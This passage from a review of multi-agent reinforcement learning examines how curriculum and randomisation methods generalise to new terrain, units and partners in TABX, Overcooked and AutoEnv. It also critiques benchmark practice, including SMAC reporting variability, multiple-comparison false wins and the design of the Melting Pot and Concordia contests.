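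These methods estimate regret from the agent's own record. One common estimate, MaxMC, is

(1/T) Σₜ [R_max − V(sₜ)]

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate of future reward at step t, and T is the length of the episode. If the agent's best run on level B scored 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.2 throughout, the estimate is 0.3. If no run has beaten 0.2, the estimate is zero, although a better player could score 0.8. Another estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results turn out better than the critic predicted and counts disappointments as zero.

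Some researchers have replaced regret with learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when the agent solves the level half the time and falls to 0.09 when it solves it nine times in ten. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites earlier work in which both common regret estimates correlated poorly with learnability. A program that uses these estimates may therefore train the agent heavily on levels it has already mastered or can't yet solve. Learnability can also miss useful levels, because it is zero for every level the agent has never solved, including those it could learn to solve.

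### New terrain and new units

Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods in TABX, where they could vary terrain and units separately: domain randomisation, two versions of PLR, ACCEL, and one that selects levels by learnability. They built four training scenarios, each with a fixed line-up of units and six terrain zones. In some runs, the type, position, size and strength of the zones changed from level to level. In others, the units' health, speed and attack damage changed. All teams trained with MAPPO for 50 million steps against scripted opponents that acted at random half the time.

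For each scenario, the researchers then tested the teams on three terrain layouts and with four line-ups, against the same enemy units as before. One line-up had the same unit types as in training, and the other three replaced some of them. For example, a team that trained as two farmers, a mammoth and two archers also had to fight as an assassin, three kings and a cannon.

Most methods improved considerably on new terrain. In the tests with new units, every method had an average win rate below 50%, and plain randomisation did significantly better than the replay-based methods. When Lee and colleagues varied the skill of the scripted opponents, average win rates were higher than with either new units or new terrain.

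The unit tests introduced demanding changes. A cannon can hit a target 40 units away, compared with 27 for an archer and 2.5 for a farmer. Lee and colleagues do not list attack range among the attributes varied in training, so the agents may have had no practice with some of what was new.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results to the range of possible unit settings. Several attributes vary for every agent, so they say the units have more possible settings than the terrain, with a wider range of effects. They argue that methods that repeatedly direct training towards promising levels work poorly with so many possibilities and make learning unstable. Randomisation may work better because an agent's attributes determine what its actions do, so the agent needs experience with many different values.

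Lee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by varying one attribute at a time during training. Teams that trained with varied health won much less often than teams that trained with varied speed or attack damage. They conclude that health is the main obstacle, because changing it makes battles much easier or much harder.

This fits the idea that a wide range of difficulty causes trouble, but it can't show that the number of settings matters, because each version varied only one attribute. The agents coped better with the terrain even though it had more settings by a simple count, which suggests that more settings don't by themselves make adapting harder. The training teams had five to nine units with three attributes each, or 15 to 27 numbers, while the terrain had six zones, each with a type, two coordinates, two widths and a strength, or 36 numbers.

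Training with varied health may also be poor preparation for line-ups that differ in speed, damage and range as well. A more direct test would narrow the range of health, keep the number of settings the same, and check whether the replay-based methods then perform as well as randomisation.

### Many kitchens or many partners

New partners cause a different problem, because agents that train with copies of themselves, called self-play, often settle on arbitrary conventions. In Overcooked, a pair might always walk clockwise around the counter, so a new partner who walks anticlockwise blocks the way. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a new partner without practicing together first.

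The usual remedy is to train with many partners. Fictitious co-play, for example, first trains several self-play agents and saves copies of them at different stages of learning. It then trains a new agent, the cooperator, to work with all of them in one kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the reverse, training one agent with copies of itself in many kitchens. If S is the team's score, π the agent, πᵢ a partner and m a kitchen, the two methods maximise these averages:

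- many partners, one kitchen: E over πᵢ of S(πᵢ, π, m)
- one partner, many kitchens: E over m of S(π, π, m)

The first experiment used a game much like Red and Blue's, in which two agents on a five-by-five grid have to stand on different marked squares. When the squares never move, self-play agents might learn that one always goes up and the other down, which fails if both agents in a new pair learned to go up. Agents trained on random positions scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had not seen, close to the 0.955 of an ideal player.

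In Overcooked, each agent trained for three billion steps. On the five standard layouts, agents trained on varied kitchens did better with unfamiliar AI partners than all the single-kitchen agents, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained on those layouts. On 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play agents scored zero.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the hardest standard kitchens. Agents that had trained in many kitchens scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did. They scored lower than agents trained with E3T, which pairs an agent with a noisy copy of itself, but the E3T agents had trained in the test kitchens. People still preferred the agents that had trained in many kitchens. Those agents collided with them less often and seemed to adapt more readily.

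Jha and colleagues conclude that agents learn general norms of cooperation from varied kitchens, such as staying out of a partner's way. A simpler possibility is that varied kitchens help because they put agents in many more situations. Gessler and colleagues found that failures with new partners in the original Overcooked come largely from agents reaching situations they never met in training, so this wider experience could help agents work with strangers even if they learn nothing general about cooperation.

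The test kitchens were also only partly new to the agents. The generator made training kitchens by taking the walls from the five standard layouts, moving the pots, ingredients and serving counters, and sometimes rotating the result. It rejected a kitchen only if the objects were in the same places as in a test kitchen. The study therefore tested new partners and new arrangements of objects, but the agents had already practised within the same walls.

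### Kitchens built from scratch

In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) set a harder test. A generator builds the training kitchens by placing up to 15 walls along with the pots, ingredients and other objects, without reusing the test kitchens' walls or checking that cooking is possible. The researchers trained agents with MAPPO for about 400 million steps, using two main kinds of network: a standard one and one that divides its work among several smaller "expert" networks. The table gives average rewards on the five standard kitchens, where each soup is worth 20 points.

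| Training method | Standard network | Network with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 2.84 | 4.21 |
| PLR | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| ACCEL | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 13.12 |
| Training on the test kitchens themselves | 204.44 | 216.76 |

Even agents trained with the best method delivered less than one soup per episode on average, compared with nearly 11 for agents that had trained on the test kitchens. The low-scoring agents were playing with copies of themselves, so the new layouts alone were enough to make them fail. With unfamiliar partners, PAIRED agents often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random.

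Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the random training kitchens were impossible and many others required long, inefficient routes. They think PAIRED did best because its designer learns to build useful kitchens instead of relying on chance. But PAIRED did best only with the larger network, and domain randomisation scored higher with the standard one. PLR and ACCEL did worse than randomisation with both networks, as the replay-based methods did with new units in TABX.

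Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them on 32 further kitchens, most of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of a simple square room. The agents averaged 0.46 points, compared with 19.9 for PAIRED and 13.1 for randomisation. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that the agents' earlier success depended heavily on familiar wall layouts.

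Jha and colleagues criticize the challenge for training agents partly on impossible kitchens. Their own generator always puts the essential objects within reach. They also trained their agents for more than seven times as long. The two studies differ in the quality of the training kitchens, the amount of training and the novelty of the test, and any of these could account for much of the gap. An experiment could separate these factors by training agents on kitchens with the walls of four standard layouts and testing them on the fifth.

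### Varying both at once

Combining varied kitchens with varied partners can lower scores, even if each helps on its own. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partner to training in many kitchens, the average score with new partners on the five standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect that so much variation requires larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained six self-play agents, each in many kitchens, and saved an early, a middle and a late version of each. A new agent then practised with all 18 versions, again in many kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without anticipating what the partner will do.

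The first experiment used a foraging game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. New goal positions and new partners could be tested separately. Agents trained only on varied positions did well in new positions with a familiar partner, but did worse with a new partner. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and varied partners.

This seems to conflict with the near-perfect result on the two marked squares. The results may differ because the right choice is obvious more often in the two-square task. When agents need different squares, one way of dividing them is usually shorter, and two agents that haven't trained together can both see which. If they instead have to choose the same goal, each may start nearer to a different one, so they need a convention for choosing. Jha and colleagues saw something similar when they added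 a second pair of squares that agents could use instead. The score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404, although this was still higher than for agents trained with many partners on one layout.

In Overcooked, agents trained with both kinds of variety did better than every method they were compared with, both with AI partners and with 73 human participants. Scores dropped clearly when Zhang, Liang and colleagues removed the prediction task, so that task helped too. The comparison did not include E3T, the method that had scored highest with people in the earlier study. The kitchens came from Jha and colleagues' generator, so these agents had also practised within the walls of the test kitchens. They needed more training in total because the learner had to train the six partners first.

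### New rules

All these agents faced new layouts, units or partners in a game whose basic rules stayed the same. AutoEnv, which uses language models to build environments, makes it possible to test agents under different rules. Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran seven language models in its 36 environments, which differ in their goals, actions, rewards and what the agent can see. Average scores ranged from 12% of the estimated maximum for GPT-4o-mini to 49% for o3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

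Part of the difficulty comes from how the rules are described. Models scored higher on average in the environments with deliberately misleading descriptions than in the others. But when the researchers took environments with accurate descriptions and reversed only the wording, scores fell by 68.8%. The misleading descriptions therefore made the task harder, and the original environments that used them were probably simpler in other ways. The drop also shows how much the models rely on the usual meanings of words when they meet new rules.

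The researchers then let agents learn from experience, mostly by having a language model analyse their attempts and rewrite their instructions or code. Each agent practised on some levels of an environment and was tested on other levels of the same one. These experiments therefore show whether a single way of learning works in many environments, not whether practice in many environments prepares an agent for a new one.

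In a set of six environments, the best method raised the average score by 8 points. Across all 36, the best method raised it by only 3 points, from 39.4% to 42.4%. Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that the benefit of any one method shrinks as environments become more diverse.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the 8-point gain came from DeepSeek-V3.1 with a choice of eight methods, while the 36-environment test used Gemini 2.5 Flash and only four of them. With those four methods, DeepSeek's best gain on the six environments was 5.8 points. In the paper's graph, the average gain falls steadily as environments are added because the researchers added them in order of gain, starting with the largest.

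Choosing the best of the four methods separately for each environment would have raised the score to 47.8%. Different environments probably suit different methods, since some methods lowered the score in environments where others raised it. But the 47.8% figure comes from picking the winners after seeing the results, and some of them will have won by luck. A fairer test would choose each method by its results on the practice levels, then measure it on levels not used to choose it.

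## Do configurable environments make test results more trustworthy?

Configurable environments give researchers more chances to select a favorable result after running their tests, because they can choose the configuration as well as the method. A fixed test prevents them from choosing the configuration, but agents can score well on it without having the skill its designers wanted to measure.

### A shared test and its limits

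The main advantage of a fixed test is that laboratories can compare their results. If each laboratory uses its own configuration, someone has to rerun the methods before comparing any two of them. A fixed task also stops researchers from adjusting the test to suit their own method.

Using the same task has not been enough to make results consistent. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022. They found that papers reported very different win rates for the same algorithm, QMIX, on the same SMAC map. Software version and training length explained part of the variation. But win rates still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other reported detail, so some unreported detail must have affected the results.

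Agents can also memorise a fixed task, as they did on many SMAC maps, and a single score can't show what it depends on.

*CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) describes a benchmark in which simulated robots have to reach their goals without colliding. It compares trained policies with a conventional route planner that knows the whole map but ignores other moving robots. On maps with randomly scattered obstacles, agents trained with MAPPO reached their goals 83% of the time, compared with 68% for the planner. In mazes, the planner did better, with 69% to MAPPO's 57%. A researcher who tested only one type of map could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the map chosen.

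### Twenty chances to win

Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it the winner. If a researcher compares them in 20 independent configurations, the chance of at least one false win is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A researcher who reports only the best configuration can therefore claim an improvement 64% of the time when the new method is no better. If the 5% covers errors in both directions, only half of them favour the new method, and the figure falls to 40%. It also falls if the configurations are similar, because their results then tend to agree.

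Lowering the significance threshold for each comparison from 5% to 0.25% brings the overall chance of a false win back below 5%. But under standard assumptions, a real improvement that a test at 5% would detect 80% of the time is then detected in any given configuration only about 37% of the time. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by deciding in advance to judge the methods by their average over all 20 configurations, or by retesting an apparent win with new training runs, which a false win would pass only 5% of the time.

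Fixed tests have a similar problem. If 20 laboratories each independently test a useless change on one fixed task, the chance that at least one finds a false win is again 64%. If only the winners publish, readers can't see the failed attempts.

Selection can also hide a real difference. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed data from the original SMAC experiments, which had five training runs per algorithm on each of 14 maps. Over all 14, QMIX did better than value decomposition networks, the simpler method it builds on. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference in performance disappeared and the simpler method seemed to learn faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher could search for a selection that gives the result they want. The reanalysis doesn't show how often anyone has done so.

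### How researchers chose their tests

Researchers had a lot of room to choose which scenarios to report in the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed. Many papers used a single environment, often SMAC or the particle world, and typically only a few of its scenarios. Researchers had not agreed on a set of SMAC maps. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, so readers couldn't judge whether a difference was larger than chance would produce.

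The best win rates on most popular SMAC maps were already near the maximum, so Gorsane and colleagues ask whether researchers had fitted their methods to SMAC. Whatever the reason, when several methods win nearly every battle on a map, researchers can no longer use that map to tell which method is better.

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a newer count by an overlapping team, added 29 papers published between April and December 2022 and found little improvement. SMAC and the particle world were still the most popular environments, and reported results for QMIX still varied widely. The share of papers that gave their number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, though with so few papers this could be chance. Encouragingly, researchers used fewer of the easy SMAC maps.

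Both counts end in 2022, before TABX, Sorrel and AutoEnv existed. They show that researchers had too much freedom even when scenarios were mostly fixed, but we can't tell from them whether newer simulators have made selection more common.

### Publishing and fixing the configurations

The simplest remedy is to publish each configuration with a version number. TABX makes this easy because a scenario is a set of numbers that others can load. Another laboratory can then repeat the test, but it still can't tell whether the researcher tried 19 other configurations first.

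Reporting every configuration tried would solve that problem if readers could check that the report was complete. With continuous settings, it may also be unclear what counts as one attempt, since a researcher might move a slider dozens of times while designing a scenario. Readers can more easily verify that the researcher chose the test configurations before training began, provided the researcher published the plan with a date.

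Gorsane and colleagues recommend that an environment's designers, rather than the researchers who use it, specify a minimum set of scenarios that everyone must use, along with exact settings. This combines an adjustable simulator with a fixed test. Singh and colleagues point out that a set chosen by hand reflects the designers' biases, and that it can be hard to tell which scenarios are useful until researchers have overfitted to them.

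Testing on several benchmarks makes the result less dependent on one peculiar scenario, but the computing time adds up quickly. Training four algorithms ten times each on 14 maps takes 560 runs. Pshenitsyn and colleagues trained 532 models for their experiments, which took about 1,000 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Additional benchmarks help less if they share a weakness, such as rewarding agents that ignore their teammates.

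Another remedy is to train on one set of configurations and test on another. *CAMAR* has three levels of such tests. The easy level changes only the robots' starting positions and goals. The medium level changes the obstacles and the number of robots but keeps the same general type of map. The hard level uses street maps of a type the robots have never seen, often with a different number of robots. When both the map type and the number of robots change, a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

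Gorsane and colleagues recommend more randomly generated tests but acknowledge that these can make small improvements harder to measure. They think a fixed set of tests may still be better for answering a narrow question about an algorithm.

### Testing agents with strangers

Melting Pot, the collection that includes Commons Harvest and Clean Up, changes the partners for the test instead of the map. Researchers can train their agents in a game as much as they like, then test them in the same game with a "background population" of unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes resident mode, in which the trained agents are the majority, from visitor mode, in which they are the minority.

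The original paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), gives examples from a cooking game. In one test, a trained agent joins three unfamiliar agents that have their own way of working together, and it has to help without getting in their way. In another, each of the three unfamiliar agents tries to do every job itself, so the trained agent does better by working independently. An agent that always behaves the same way would probably fail one of these tests.

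*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which teams prepared for four games using 22 public scenarios, then faced 51 scenarios with hidden partners. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best existing baseline.

The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Each game had its own set, which included ways for the entry's agents to recognise one another. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, in a game about claiming territory these agents began by turning and firing a beam in a set pattern. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger and attacked it if it was within reach. Hiding the strangers' policies didn't prevent this, because the method works against any agent that doesn't know the signal.

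The scoring rule made such tactics worthwhile because a team's score was the average reward of its own agents, so harming strangers did not lower its score. Trivedi and colleagues found that strangers often did badly when they played with high-scoring teams, especially teams that used hand-written rules. One video shows two agents from the same team eliminating the only stranger and then dividing the territory between them. The organisers conclude that they should also have measured how others did, and should have ranked teams separately for each game, since the top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others.

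For ten days, teams could also see their scores on 12 of the 51 hidden test scenarios and adjust their entries, and those 12 counted towards the final result. The organisers suspect that the remaining scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

A successor contest in 2024 used language-model agents in text-based games, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. All had to use the same small model, Gemma 2, so teams competed only on the code around it. The average score on 14 hidden scenarios was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline.

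Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have overfitted to the development scenarios. But some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners, so part of the drop may have come from a harder test. Running the baseline on both sets of scenarios would help separate the two explanations. The low average is also weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than Gemma 2.

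### When a test measures something else

Even a well-hidden test is misleading if it doesn't require the skill it is named after. The Melting Pot organisers had labelled the 51 scenarios with 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and teaching. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that three of the labels applied to exactly the same scenarios as others. Six of the remaining 13 were not associated with lower scores. Those demands may have been easy to meet, or the scenarios may have been easier in other ways.

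Tešić and colleagues used the other seven demands to estimate each entry's abilities. They also estimated a "base chance", which they interpret as how well an entry does when a scenario makes none of these demands. The best entries had a high base chance, and Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams had specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

Their formula gives only weak support for the claim that winning teams didn't need to cooperate with the strangers. It predicts a score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability to meet that demand if the scenario makes it, or the entry's base chance ρ if it doesn't. If a scenario demands only reciprocity, and the entry's ability at reciprocity is θ, the predicted score is ρ⁶θ. A high base chance therefore raises the prediction even in scenarios that require cooperation, and may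 only mean that the entry scores well in general. The strangers' poor results are better evidence for the claim.

For the 2024 contest, the organisers chose the labels before anyone competed, so the results couldn't influence that choice. Scores were lower where the labels included skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination. But some labels applied to only one of the five games. "Coordination", for example, appeared only in a game about choosing a pub, so its effect can't be separated from everything else that made that game hard.

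Generated environments can also contain plain mistakes. Ten of AutoEnv's 100 themes led to environments that failed to run properly. Of the 25 themes that people reviewed first, 20 passed every check, compared with 45 of the 75 that weren't reviewed. Zhang, Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer inconsistent rules, but the samples are small and much of the difference could be due to chance.

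Passing the checks doesn't guarantee a sound test. Agents occasionally scored above 100% because the program had underestimated the highest possible reward. The claim that AutoEnv separates strong models from weak ones is also somewhat circular, because its reliability check compared GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the benchmark therefore partly builds in their ranking.

TABX has been useful mainly for showing what controlled tests could do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are mostly illustrative and don't yet provide fundamentally new insights into the algorithms. They also point out that a battle simulator can't test skills such as sharing resources or developing a way to communicate. Even hundreds of adjustable settings won't help an experimenter who wants to study those skills.

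### What others need to repeat a test

Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard procedure for testing cooperative learning methods. Each method gets ten independent training runs on each task, twice as many as in the TABX experiments. During training, the researcher tests the agents for 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps. At the end, the best version found during training plays 320 new episodes, because its high score in a short test was probably partly luck.

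To combine results from several tasks, Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They also rescale each task's scores so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 1. The rescaled scores therefore depend on which methods the researcher includes. If two methods score 8 and 10, they become 0 and 1. Adding a third method that scores 0 raises the first method's rescaled score from 0 to 0.8, although its original score is still 8. Readers therefore need the original scores too, and Gorsane and colleagues ask researchers to publish their raw data and code.

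A configurable environment requires further details, because settings that were once part of the benchmark are now choices made by the experimenter. For Red and Blue, a complete report would include the following:

| What to state | For Red and Blue |
|---|---|
| Software | The version of the simulator and any wrappers |
| Rules | Grid size, marked squares, chance of a failed move, what happens in a collision, and episode length, including settings left at their defaults |
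| Observations and rewards | What each robot sees, and exactly when each one earns a point |
| Interaction | Who moves first, whether the robots can send messages, and which partners they meet in the test |
| Access during training | Whether the learner could read the whole grid or return to saved states |
| Choice of configurations | Every layout tried, and which ones the researcher chose before seeing results |
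| Training and test sets | How the researcher generated each set, and which layouts were rejected |
| Training | The algorithm, network, number of steps, and effort spent tuning each method |
| Results | The score from every training run in every configuration, as well as the average |

Random seeds are useful but can't replace the configurations, because the same seed may produce a different grid if a new version of the simulator draws its random numbers in a different order. Pshenitsyn and colleagues fix the seeds and also publish their test maps and evaluation scripts. When the test includes other agents, the researcher also has to publish those agents' trained policies, because a partner retrained from the same instructions may learn different behavior.
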